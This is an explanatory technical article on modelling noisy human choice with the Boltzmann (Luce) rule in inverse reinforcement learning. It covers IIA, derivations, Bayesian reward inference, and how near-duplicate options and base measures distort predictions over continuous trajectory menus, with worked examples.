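# Modelling noisy human choice over continuous options: Boltzmann rationality and similarity between options

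## How noisy human choice is modelled and why rewards are inferred from it

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. An observer, usually a computer program, watches someone drive, reach for a cup or pick a route, and tries to find their reward function, a rule that gives every possible course of action a number, higher for the ones the person likes better. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and produces behaviour. IRL requires a model of how people choose based on what they want, and the model must include some noise because people are not perfectly consistent. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*,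 trace it to econometrics and mathematical psychology, where the options were few and distinct. Roboticists now apply it to all the paths an arm or a car could take, which form a continuum.

Researchers infer rewards from human behaviour mostly because rewards are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver trades off many things at once and few drivers could say how much weight they give each. Copying the behaviour directly would avoid the need for a reward, but the copy is of little use once the surroundings change, whereas a machine with a reward can work out a new plan. This is why *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) calls the reward the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task.

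Economists, too, have long wanted to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data show almost nothing about how Danes would behave under a lower tax, and a model of their preferences is one of the few ways to find out. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of is at Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

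### Why perfect rationality will not do

Suppose a person walks every morning from a door to a desk, with a table in between. She can go round the table on the left, go round it on the right, or climb over it. These three options are her menu. Each option is a trajectory, a whole course of action from start to finish. An observer describes a trajectory by a feature vector, the list of numbers on which its reward depends. Here the features are the length of the walk and the distance she keeps from the table. Let her reward be minus one for every metre walked plus three for every metre of distance from the table. In symbols, $R(\xi) = \theta \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the trajectory, $\phi(\xi)$ is its feature vector and $\theta = (-1, 3)$ contains the weights, which the observer does not know and wants to infer.

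| Option | Length (m) | Distance from table (m) | Reward | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 1 | −3 | 66.5% | 95.0% |
| Right | 7 | 1 | −4 | 24.5% | 4.7% |
| Over | 5 | 0 | −5 | 9.0% | 0.2% |

(The last two columns come from the Boltzmann formula below.)

Early work on IRL did not model choices as probabilistic. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell inferred a reward from observed behaviour by assuming that the behaviour was optimal. An optimal walker with these weights goes left every time. But she might go left on nine mornings out of ten and right on the other, say because she was reading her phone. Going right can be optimal only if she does not mind the extra metre, and going left can be optimal only if she does not enjoy it. Only weights that put exactly zero on length are consistent with both observations.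 One slip therefore rules out the true reward, and no number of later trips round the left side can reinstate it. The rewards that remain include the one that is zero everywhere, which is uninformative because it makes all behaviour optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that quite often no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This can happen because the person behaves imperfectly or because the observer is missing information. For example, the person may have avoided a puddle that the feature vector doesn't include. The noise in a choice model therefore represents both the person's mistakes and whatever the observer left out, and the data alone are seldom enough to tell them apart.

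### Luce's rule and the Boltzmann formula

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the standard repair in 1959. Give each option $o$ a positive number $v(o)$ for its desirability, and let the person choose it with probability

$$P(o) = \frac{v(o)}{\sum_{\bar o} v(\bar o)},$$

where the sum runs over the whole menu. An option twice as desirable as another gets chosen twice as often. If desirability is an exponential function of reward, $v(o) = e^{\beta R(o)}$, the rule becomes the Boltzmann formula:

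$$P(o) = \frac{e^{\beta R(o)}}{\sum_{\bar o} e^{\beta R(\bar o)}}.$$

The denominator, called the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ all options are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, nearly all the probability goes to the best option.

For the walker at $\beta = 1$, the three exponentials are $e^{-3} = 0.0498$, $e^{-4} = 0.0183$ and $e^{-5} = 0.0067$, which sum to 0.0748. Dividing each by the sum gives the tabulated probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. At $\beta = 3$, with the same rewards, the walker takes the wrong side about one morning in twenty and climbs over the table about twice in a thousand mornings. The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, because adding ten to all three would multiply every exponential by the same factor.

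When the menu is a continuum of trajectories, Bobu and colleagues write the model as a probability density, with an integral in place of the sum (they set $\beta$ to one):

$$p(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi))}}{\int e^{R(\phi(\bar\xi))}\, d\bar\xi}.$$

Replacing the sum with an integral requires a way to count trajectories, and the number of trajectories of each kind now affects the result.

Luce's rule has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two options do not change when other options join or leave the menu. One line is enough to see it, since the sum is the same for both options and cancels:

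$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \frac{v(a)/\sum_{\bar o} v(\bar o)}{v(b)/\sum_{\bar o} v(\bar o)} = \frac{v(a)}{v(b)}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the walker's odds of left against right are $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1. If a cabinet is bolted onto the table so that she can no longer climb over it, the probability of left rises to 73.1 per cent and that of right to 26.9, but the odds are still 2.7 to 1. Conversely, if IIA is true of a person and every option has some chance of being picked, we can define $v(o)$ as the odds of $o$ against any fixed option. Those odds are the same in every menu, so Luce's rule follows.

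Other plausible kinds of noise violate IIA. Suppose someone picks the best option 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks from the whole menu at random. If there are three options and left is the best, she chooses left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.1, so the odds are 8 to 1. Without the third option, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, and the odds drop to 5.7 to 1, although nothing about left or right has changed. Whether people satisfy IIA is an empirical question, but it is hard to settle fully. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that Luce's characterisation requires choice data from every possible menu, which most experiments and surveys cannot collect. The best-known problem involves near-duplicates, options so alike that the person sees them as versions of one option, because Luce's rule gives each version a full share of the probability.

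### Four ways to reach the formula

Several independent arguments lead to the Boltzmann formula, but they make quite different claims about the person choosing. Calling the model "well justified" is therefore unclear without saying which argument justifies it.

Luce's axiom (IIA) is the oldest route to the Boltzmann formula. It describes a pattern in people's choices across menus, which experimenters can test, but it doesn't explain how people choose or why they make mistakes. IIA implies that each option has some desirability $v$. Getting the formula also requires assuming that $v$ is an exponential function of reward.

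The second route adds noise to the rewards. Suppose the person always takes the option with the highest total $R(o) + \varepsilon(o)$, where $\varepsilon(o)$ is a random shock drawn separately for each option. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail, which arises as the limit for the largest of many random draws), the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann, with $\beta$ equal to one over the scale of the shocks. In the econometric reading that Rawat and Rust describe, the person knows her shocks and the observer does not, so she is perfectly rational and her behaviour only looks random to the observer. The Gumbel distribution is chosen for convenience. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive but defend it because it saves computation, since normally distributed shocks give no such closed formula. One can also read the shocks as errors of perception,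 which would make her fallible, but the choice probabilities are the same.

Ziebart and colleagues derived the Boltzmann formula in a third way, starting from the observer's ignorance. They look for a probability distribution over paths that reproduces the average feature vector of the demonstrated paths. Usually many distributions do, so they pick the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, because any other would imply preferences among paths that the data do not support. They find it by maximising $-\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi)$ while holding the feature averages at their observed values and the total probability at one. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log P(\xi) = \theta\cdot\phi(\xi) + \text{constant}$, which is the Boltzmann formula. The weights $\theta$ are the multipliers that enforce the feature constraints, and they absorb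 $\beta$.

This is maximum-entropy IRL, and in practice it means adjusting the weights until the model's average features match the person's. Ziebart and colleagues tried it on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS traces covered more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They described each path by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4 per cent for a model that picks the fastest route and 75.3 per cent for an earlier IRL method that looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route beats the alternatives by a margin. This is a solid result for prediction but weak evidence about how drivers think, because the method is derived from a rule for cautious statistics, not from a theory of drivers' minds. The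 model also depends on which paths are included, since its feature averages are taken over those paths, and the researchers fitted the weights on a restricted class of reasonably good paths to save computing time.

Only the fourth route is plainly a model of bounded rationality. Here thinking has a price. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a plain account of a 2013 argument by Ortega and Braun: a person begins with no leaning towards any option and has to spend effort to find out which ones are good. She maximises

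$$\sum_o P(o)R(o) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_o P(o)\log\frac{P(o)}{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of options. The first term is her expected reward. The second is the cost of moving away from a uniform choice, and the best compromise between the two is Boltzmann. A large $\beta$ means cheap thinking. (A person who starts with a leaning gets a different formula, in which the starting probabilities multiply the exponentials.) Matějka and McKay reached the same form in 2015 from a cost on gathering information, though Rawat and Rust point out that theirs is a one-shot model: in a sequence of choices the person's growing knowledge would have to be part of the state.

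Even on this last reading, Boltzmann rationality allows only one kind of error. Better options are always more likely than worse ones, and small mistakes are more common than large ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people also err systematically: they respond to how a choice is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge small probabilities. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone crossing a city who, out of habit, considers only walking or taking a taxi and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. An observer who treats her failure to cycle as random noise will conclude that she likes sitting in taxis. No value of $\beta$ fixes that, because the observer's list of her options includes one she never considered.

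### What Pitis's theorem adds

Pitis (2026) gives the newest and most complete derivation in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Pitis considers an agent that makes a sequence of choices, each among finitely many actions, and examines what follows from a few conditions on how the agent chooses and how it values having a choice. When the environment imposes a lottery, the agent obeys ordinary expected-utility theory and keeps its preferences consistent over time. Pitis adds two pairs of axioms for the agent's own choices.

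The first two conditions concern probabilities. The odds between two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, which Pitis calls Policy IIA, and a better action must be more likely than a worse one. The other two concern the value of a menu. Improving an action must never make the menu worth less, and the probability of an action must depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed ("Value IIA"). If there are at least three actions, an agent meets all four conditions if and only if it follows the Boltzmann formula for some $\beta > 0$ and values each menu at the expected value of its choice from it plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy of its choice probabilities.

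The step that produces the exponential is short, and the walker can illustrate it. Let $\psi(d)$ be the odds between two options whose values differ by $d$. Left beats right by 1 and right beats climbing over by 1, so left beats climbing over by 2. Odds multiply along the chain, hence $\psi(1)\,\psi(1) = \psi(2)$, and in general

$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2).$$

The only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, $\psi(d) = e^{\beta d}$. This derivation needs a third option, because with only two, any formula in which the odds rise with the difference in value satisfies the assumptions, including the one that normally distributed shocks give. An experiment that offers people only two options therefore cannot single out the Boltzmann model on these grounds.

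The theorem gives designers of artificial agents a fair amount of support for using the formula, since anyone who accepts the axioms has no other formula to choose. Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA is a strong assumption and that much of the result depends on it. The theorem gives less support for using the formula to model people. Pitis uses the axioms to say what an agent should do, whereas Luce wanted to describe human choice, and the fact that a rule would be sensible for a machine is not evidence that people follow it. The part of the proof that bears on people is the first step, which is essentially Luce's. Its premise is stronger than plain IIA because it requires a given gap in reward to produce the same odds at every level of reward. Pitis also notes that IIA fails when actions are similar or correlated. Pitis expects the argument to extend to continuous menus, but only relative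 to a base measure, which sets how much each region of the menu counts before reward is considered. The axioms do not determine this measure, so it has to be chosen separately.

### What choices cannot reveal about the scale of a reward

None of these derivations fixes $\beta$, and neither can any amount of choice data. The formula contains $\beta$ and $R$ only as a product. Double every reward and halve $\beta$, and all the probabilities stay as they were:

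$$\beta R = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,(\alpha R) \quad\text{for any } \alpha > 0.$$

The walker who goes left on 66.5 per cent of mornings may have rewards of −3, −4 and −5 and a $\beta$ of 1, or equally rewards of −6, −8 and −10 and a $\beta$ of one half. In the second case she minds each wasted metre twice as much but is half as careful. An observer of her choices cannot tell strong preferences pursued carelessly from weak ones pursued carefully. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right value of $\beta$ is meaningless until someone has fixed the scale of the reward.

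In practice, modellers either set $\beta$ to a convenient number or fix the size of the weights and estimate $\beta$. Either way, choices still determine the ratio between weights. The walker's choices show that a metre of distance from the table is worth three metres of walking to her. This ratio is enough for a robot to plan on her behalf, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best plan unchanged. The scale, which her choices don't determine, matters when comparing two people. If one chooses more consistently, she may care more or she may be more careful, and a modeller who gives both people the same $\beta$ implicitly assumes that she cares more.

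The ambiguity is greater in problems with many steps. Rawat and Rust show that whole families of reward functions, differing in when they give reward, predict identical behaviour in the environment where the observer collected the data. They can predict different behaviour once the environment changes, which is when the observer needs the inferred reward. One remedy is to observe the person in two sufficiently different environments.

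### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

With a noisy choice model in hand, an observer can treat behaviour as evidence. Ramachandran and Amir proposed to start with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before seeing any behaviour, and to update it by Bayes' rule. For a demonstrated trajectory $\xi$ and candidate weights $\theta$,

$$P(\theta \mid \xi) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\; \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(\xi)}}{\int e^{\beta R_\theta(\bar\xi)}\,d\bar\xi}.$$

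A candidate reward becomes more probable if it makes the person's choice likely compared with everything else she could have done. The result is a probability distribution over rewards, which suits this problem because several rewards usually explain the same behaviour. The coefficient $\beta$ represents how far to trust the demonstrator, who need not be infallible, as Ramachandran and Amir stress.

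Suppose the observer starts with two equally probable candidates for the walker's reward, the true $\theta = (-1, 3)$ and $\theta = (0, 3)$, which describes a person who keeps clear of tables and does not mind how far she walks. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a trip round the right side is 0.245 under the first and 0.488 under the second. If the observer sees only the morning of the slip, the probability of the true reward falls from 50 to 33 per cent. After nine trips round the left as well, it rises to 89 per cent. When the observer assumed perfect rationality, it was zero after the same ten mornings.

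The formula above applies the Boltzmann form to whole paths, as Ziebart and colleagues did. The original method, by Ramachandran and Amir, applied it to single actions, each scored by the best total reward obtainable after taking it. The two models can give different probabilities, as in Ziebart and colleagues' example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The action model's probabilities change on the return journey because the forks are in different places.

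Both versions need a normaliser, which affects the inference because each candidate reward has its own. It sums over every option the observer believes was open to the person. Suppose those options include a hundred slightly different paths round the right of the table and only one round the left. A candidate reward that favours the right side then has its probability spread over a hundred paths, so seeing the person take any one of them supports that candidate correspondingly less.

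## How to tell whether similar options are distorting a Boltzmann model

The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out the best-known weakness of Luce's rule in a 1960 review of Luce's book. He imagined a listener choosing between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony, then added the same symphony under a different conductor. The second Beethoven version gives her no reason to choose Debussy less often. But under Luce's rule, IIA keeps the odds between the quartet and the first Beethoven version fixed, so the second version takes probability from both in proportion to their original probabilities.

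Economists now usually illustrate this problem with buses. In Blavatskyy's (2023) version, a traveller chooses between a car and a blue bus, and then gains a third option, a red bus essentially identical to the blue one. The probability that she takes the car stays the same, and the probability that she takes the blue bus halves. If she originally chose the car and the blue bus equally often, she now drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. Luce's rule instead gives each of the three options a probability of one third.

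Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, describe a more extreme case of what econometricians call the duplicates problem. A traveller can take a train or one of three buses that differ only in colour. When only the train and one bus are on offer, she takes the bus with probability 0.6. When all four are on offer, she takes the train with probability 0.4 and each bus with probability 0.2. Each bus is therefore chosen more often than the train in a pair but less often in the full menu. A Luce rule fitted to the pairs makes each bus 1.5 times as desirable as the train, so it predicts that she takes a bus 82 per cent of the time in the full menu, when she actually does so 60 per cent of the time.

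Whether two options are near-duplicates depends on the person choosing. A traveller who cares about colour does not treat the three buses as one option, however alike they are mechanically. Gul and colleagues therefore define two options as duplicates if swapping one for the other, in any menu, leaves the probability of choosing each of the remaining options unchanged.

Overlap can also be partial. In another of their examples, a large airline flies to two destinations, and two small airlines fly to one each. The two small airlines together duplicate the large one, though no single airline duplicates another. The traveller likes both destinations equally and does not care which airline she flies. Offered the large airline and one small one, she takes the large one with probability 3/4, because she always takes it to the destination that only it serves and takes it half the time to the other.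 When the second small airline is added, that probability falls to 1/2, whereas Luce's rule predicts 3/5.

### How much reward a crowd of options is worth

Suppose now that the walker cannot climb over the table and that both ways round it are equally good. With one path on each side, the Boltzmann model predicts that she goes left with probability 0.50. If the observer adds two more paths on the right, each a few centimetres from the first, the four equally good paths get 0.25 each, so the predicted probability of going left drops to 0.25. The prediction changes only because the observer has described the right side in more detail, since the room and the walker are the same. Bobu and colleagues use the same set-up to introduce the problem.

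The size of the error follows from the formula. A group of $n$ options that all have reward $R$ contributes

$$n\,e^{\beta R} = e^{\ln n}\,e^{\beta R} = e^{\beta\left(R + \frac{\ln n}{\beta}\right)}$$

to the normaliser. That is exactly what a single option with reward $R + \ln(n)/\beta$ would contribute, so the group behaves like one option with a reward bonus of $\ln(n)/\beta$. For three paths at $\beta = 1$ the bonus is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

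| Paths on the right (one on the left, equal rewards) | P(left) | Bonus at β = 1 | Bonus at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.61 | 1.54 |

With the walker's original rewards, each metre of walking subtracts one unit, so at $\beta = 1$ listing the right side three times has the same effect as shortening that route by 1.10 metres. The right side is only one metre longer than the left, so it becomes her most likely choice, with its probability rising from 24.5 to 49.3 per cent while the left's falls from 66.5 to 44.7.

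The bonus in probability shrinks as $\beta$ grows, because a more careful chooser responds more to real differences in reward. At $\beta = 3$, the same three listings lower the probability of left only from 95.0 to 86.8 per cent. But the odds between the two sides still change by a factor of three, whatever $\beta$ is. Since we can infer only the product of $\beta$ and reward from choices, measuring the distortion in log-odds is safer, because it is always $\ln n$ for $n$ listings.

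Near-duplicates seldom have exactly equal rewards. In general, a group behaves like one option with reward $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_i e^{\beta R_i}$, which Pitis bounds between the best reward in the group and that reward plus $\ln(n)/\beta$. Bad paths therefore cause little distortion, even when there are many of them. For example, three right-hand paths with rewards of −4, −4.5 and −6 have a combined reward 0.55 above the best of them at $\beta = 1$, about half the increase from three equal paths.

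This bonus is sometimes justified. On the random-shock reading of the Boltzmann formula, it equals the amount by which the best of $n$ independent Gumbel shocks exceeds a single shock on average, which is exactly $\ln(n)/\beta$. Someone choosing between a street with three different restaurants and a street with one has good reason to favour the first, because she has three separate chances of finding something she fancies. Three paths a few centimetres apart do not offer three separate chances, because if sunlight on the right-hand side draws the walker to one of them, it draws her to all three.

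### From counting options to measuring volume

When the options form a continuum, nobody lists them, and an imbalance is harder to notice. The probability of a region of the menu is the integral of the Boltzmann density over it, and that density is proportional to $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$. Take two regions $A$ and $B$ with volumes $V_A$ and $V_B$, and suppose the reward is constant within each. The integrals then reduce to

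$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{V_A}{V_B}\;e^{\beta(R_A - R_B)}.$$

The ratio of volumes has taken the place of the ratio of counts, and the larger region gets a bonus of $\ln(V_A/V_B)/\beta$.

*Continuous Assortment Optimization with Logit Choice Probabilities under Incomplete Information* (2018) shows that the model for continuously varying products is the limit of ordinary finite models as the number of products goes to infinity, and that dividing the continuum into pieces gives a finite model again. Volume appears in the limit because an even grid over the menu puts a number of points in each region proportional to the region's volume. Making the grid ten times finer multiplies the count in every region by the same factor, which cancels in the odds, so a finer grid doesn't change the distortion. An uneven grid, however, converges to different odds.

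Paths of arms and cars are prone to this distortion because spaces of trajectories are bounded as well as continuous, as Bobu and colleagues point out. A path through open space has many slightly different neighbours, while a path that passes through a narrow gap between obstacles, or takes an arm close to its joint limits, has few.

Suppose the gap to the left of the walker's table is half a metre wide, the floor to the right is three metres wide, and all paths are equally good. If the model describes each path by a single number, her sideways position as she passes the table, then the right side has six times the volume of the left, and the model predicts that she goes right six times out of seven. If a programmer instead describes each path by five waypoints alongside the table, each free to move across the available width, the ratio of volumes becomes $6^5$, and the predicted odds rise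 from 6 to 1 to 7,776 to 1. A reward that penalises jagged paths weakens the effect, since most of the added paths zigzag, but the odds still depend on the number of waypoints, which is a programming decision unrelated to the walker.

### The same options in different coordinates

Volume also depends on which quantity the modeller uses to describe an option. Suppose a driver on an empty road can choose any speed $x$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the car's top speed, and every speed has the same reward. The Boltzmann density over $x$ is then flat, so the probability that she drives at less than half the top speed is 0.5.

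Another modeller describes the same choice by braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, so $y = x^2$. The reward is still constant, and this modeller weights the options evenly in $y$. Half the top speed corresponds to $y = 0.25$, so the probability of driving below half the top speed is now 0.25. Both modellers applied the same formula to the same options and reward. Finite menus do not have this problem, because renaming the options does not change how many there are.

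The two answers differ because equal steps in braking distance do not correspond to equal steps in speed. Since $dy = 2x\,dx$,

$$e^{\beta R}\,dy = e^{\beta R}\,2x\,dx = e^{\beta\left(R + \frac{\ln 2x}{\beta}\right)}dx.$$

Weighting evenly in $y$ is therefore the same as weighting evenly in $x$ and adding $\ln(2x)/\beta$ to the reward. At $\beta = 1$, this term gives the driver 2.20 more reward at nine tenths of the top speed than at one tenth, so the modeller has unintentionally given her a preference for higher speeds. With several coordinates, the determinant of a matrix of derivatives replaces the factor $2x$.

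Deriving the model from maximum entropy does not remove its dependence on coordinates. With no feature averages to match, the maximum-entropy distribution over an interval is uniform, and a distribution that is uniform in speed is not uniform in braking distance. The dependence is strongest for very noisy choosers. It is weaker when $\beta$ is large, because the best option is the same in all coordinates and a near-perfect chooser picks something close to it.

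### Naming a base measure

A continuous Boltzmann model is therefore incomplete until the modeller names a base measure. With the measure written as $\mu$, the model is

$$P(A) = \frac{\int_A e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,d\mu(\xi)}{\int e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,d\mu(\xi)}.$$

Once $\mu$ is fixed, the choice of coordinates doesn't affect the result. If both modellers count equal ranges of speed equally, the one using braking distance must weight each small interval of $y$ by the range of speeds it covers, and both get 0.5.

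Pitis notes that Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions, measures sets of actions by ordinary length, area or volume in whatever coordinates its user has chosen. Anyone who writes $d\xi$ in an integral without specifying a measure implicitly makes the same choice.

Recent theory is more explicit about the reference measure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) works with finite menus of actions in its main text, but its appendix on continuous actions fixes a reference measure and defines the normaliser, the Boltzmann policy and the density of the observed behaviour relative to it. The measure must be finite so that even a constant reward has a normaliser, which rules out weighting an infinite line evenly. The appendix then proves that the observed behaviour determines a single reward, given the measure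 and a separate rule that fixes the level of the reward in each state. It does not specify which measure to use.

Choices on a single menu cannot supply the answer. Pitis gives the rule for a person who starts with weights $\pi_0$ on the options:

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,\bigl(R(a) - R(b)\bigr) + \ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}.$$

Choices depend only on the sum of the two terms. If the driver often goes fast, she may enjoy speed, or fast driving may simply have more weight in the base measure, and her choices fit both explanations equally well. The modeller therefore needs evidence other than those choices to justify the base measure, such as knowledge of how the person came to consider the options or which ones she regards as the same.

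### Checking a model and its menu

Some checks need no data about people. One is to set $\beta$ to zero and see what probability the model gives to each group that matters, such as paths to the left and right of the table. Reward then has no effect, so any imbalance comes from the menu or the base measure. If the model gives the right side a probability of 6/7, that side has an advantage of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ in log-odds. The advantage is probably harmless if it is small compared with the differences in $\beta R$ that the model is supposed to detect. This is only a rough guide, because a crowded region full of bad paths matters less than its volume suggests.

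A large advantage usually has a geometric explanation that is easy to find. For example, one region may be open floor and the other a narrow gap, or one may be the middle of an arm's range and the other the positions near its joint limits. The next question is whether the person would see the paths in the crowded region as different. Someone carrying a tray of glasses may care a good deal whether they pass the table at one metre or two, but to someone with free hands those are probably the same path.

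Another check is to describe the options in different coordinates and run the model again. For example, suppose an arm with one joint can swing from horizontal to vertical. If its positions are weighted evenly by angle, the hand is below half of its maximum height one third of the time, because it reaches that height at 30 degrees out of 90. Weighting the positions evenly by height raises this to half of the time. If an important prediction changes this much between two reasonable descriptions, it depends on the choice of coordinates, and that choice needs a justification other than the reward.

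Modellers who sample their menus should also vary the sampling. For most arms and cars nobody can compute the normaliser exactly, so practitioners draw a finite set of trajectories and sum over those. If the sampler produces trajectories with density $q(\xi)$, the average over a large sample approaches

$$\int e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,q(\xi)\,d\xi,$$

so the sampler itself has become the base measure, often without anyone having decided that it should be.

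Repeated samples from one sampler differ by chance, and the differences shrink as the samples grow. Bobu and colleagues tested this on a seven-jointed arm, with ten separate sets of trajectories at each of five sizes from 10 to 1,000. In one comparison, a Boltzmann observer inferred the same most probable reward from two sets of 100 trajectories, but with quite different confidence. Samples from different samplers, such as one that perturbs a straight line and one that places waypoints at random, can differ however large they are. Dividing each trajectory's weight by $q(\xi)$ replaces the sampler's influence with even weighting in the chosen coordinates, so the result still depends on which coordinates are used.

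### Checking against people

To find out whether people treat options as near-duplicates, an experimenter has to change which options are available and observe what people choose. Pitis suggests fixing two options and checking whether the log-odds between them change as other options are added or removed. The test has to use choices made by people (or whatever agent the model describes), because a Boltzmann model keeps those log-odds constant by construction.

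In the train and three buses example, the odds of a particular bus against the train fall from 0.6 : 0.4 when they are the only two options to 0.2 : 0.4 in the full menu. The log-odds fall by $\ln 3$, exactly the bonus that the Boltzmann formula would wrongly give to three identical buses. In a simple case like this, the size of the shift shows how many options the person is treating as one. A shift of zero means she sees them as distinct, and a shift between zero and $\ln n$ means partial overlap. In the airline example, adding the second small airline moves the odds of the large airline against the first small one from 3 : 1 to 2 : 1, a change of 0.41 in log-odds.

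Bobu and colleagues built a user study on this principle. Some people saw a control menu with one good path on the left and one on the right, and others saw the same menu with two more paths added on the right. The test doesn't require knowing anyone's reward function, because the control group's choices give the odds of left against right, $\lambda$. If the added paths are as good as the original right-hand one, the Boltzmann model predicts that the probability of choosing left in the larger menu is $\lambda/(\lambda + 3)$. If people see the right side as a single option, that probability stays at $\lambda/(\lambda + 1)$.

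Such studies need a fair number of people. With 40 choices from each menu and an even split between the sides, a shift of $\ln 3$ between the left path and one right path is only about two standard errors. Adding up the choices for the three right-hand paths before comparing them with the left gives a somewhat more sensitive test.

A shift in the odds can have causes other than similarity. Occasional random picks also violate IIA, and so does learning about the old options from seeing a new one. A sensible control is to add an option that resembles neither of the original two. If the odds shift only when the new option resembles one of the originals, and shift against that one, similarity is the likely explanation.

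The swap test that defines a duplicate also needs care, because if a person follows Luce's rule, any two equally desirable options pass it, including a bus and a train. Gul and colleagues therefore add the condition that putting a duplicate into a menu that already contains the option it duplicates must not change the odds among unrelated options or take probability from them.

### When no correction is needed

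Some menus need no correction for similarity, and correcting them would introduce an error. For example, a model that lowers the probabilities of the three restaurants because they are on the same street leaves out a real reason to go there. IIA is also convenient when options are distinct to the chooser because, as Pitis points out, a designer can add or remove actions without readjusting the preferences among the rest.

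Near-duplicates do not distort a comparison between groups if every group has the same number of them. With three equally good paths on each side of the table, the factor of three cancels and the model again gives left a probability of 0.50. The base measure also does not matter to someone who already knows the reward and only wants the best path, because weighting the paths differently does not change which one has the highest reward.

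In the remaining case, the base measure describes something real. If the walker crosses the room in the dark and drifts sideways at random, a wide opening catches her more often than a narrow one, so its width belongs in the model. Labour economics has a more developed example. *A Note on the Estimation of Job Amenities and Labor Productivity* (2023) models how workers choose among firms using a random process that Cosslett and Dagsvik each introduced in 1988. This process gives the continuous formula a basis in random shocks, although *Continuous Assortment Optimization* describes it as unknown whether such a basis exists, since a person would have to take the maximum over uncountably many shocks.

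In that model, a worker chooses the best firm from a "random pool of prospects", each with its own shock, rather than from the whole continuum of firms. Let $U(y)$ be the part of the value of a firm of type $y$ that does not depend on the shock. The number of prospects that come from a small region $dy$ of firm types and have a total value above $z$ is random, with a mean proportional to $e^{\beta(U(y) - z)}\,dy$. The chance that the chosen firm comes from that region is then proportional to $e^{\beta U(y)}\,dy$, which is the continuous Boltzmann model.

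Here, volume represents how often the worker meets each type of firm. Every meeting is a separate chance of a good match, so a region with more prospects should get extra probability. The formula in the note weights firm types evenly, which is right only if prospects arrive at the same rate across the scale the modeller uses to measure type. If small firms advertise more often than large ones, the base measure should give them more weight, and the modeller could use vacancy data to estimate how much more.

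## Corrections for similar options when the menu is finite

Deleting near-duplicates from a finite menu works for buses that differ only in colour, but when options are only partly alike, it removes a real alternative. Economists and transport researchers have instead developed choice rules that keep every option on the menu and reduce the combined share of the similar ones. The earlier menu, with one route to the left of the walker's table and three equally good ones to the right, is convenient for comparing these rules. The probability of going left should rise from the Boltzmann model's 25 per cent to 50 per cent if the walker treats the right-hand routes as one option, and to a value in between if she sees them as partly alike.

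### Choosing an attribute before an option

Gul and colleagues keep Luce's rule but apply it twice. In their attribute rule, an option is a bundle of attributes, such as being a bus or flying to a certain city. Each attribute $x$ has a positive value $w_x$, and each option $s$ has it with an intensity $\eta^x_s$, a whole number that is zero if the option lacks the attribute. The person picks one of the attributes available on the menu, with probability proportional to its value. She then picks an option that has this attribute, with probability proportional to intensity:

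$$P(s) = \sum_x \frac{w_x}{\sum_y w_y}\cdot\frac{\eta^x_s}{\sum_t \eta^x_t}.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ run over the attributes that at least one option on the menu has, and $t$ runs over the options. If no two options share an attribute, the formula reduces to Luce's rule.

In the example of the train and three buses, suppose the bus attribute has value 3, the train attribute has value 2, and all intensities are one. With only one bus on the menu, the traveller picks the bus attribute, and so takes the bus, with probability 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. With three buses, she still picks the bus attribute with probability 0.6, then chooses among the buses with equal probability. She therefore takes each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4.

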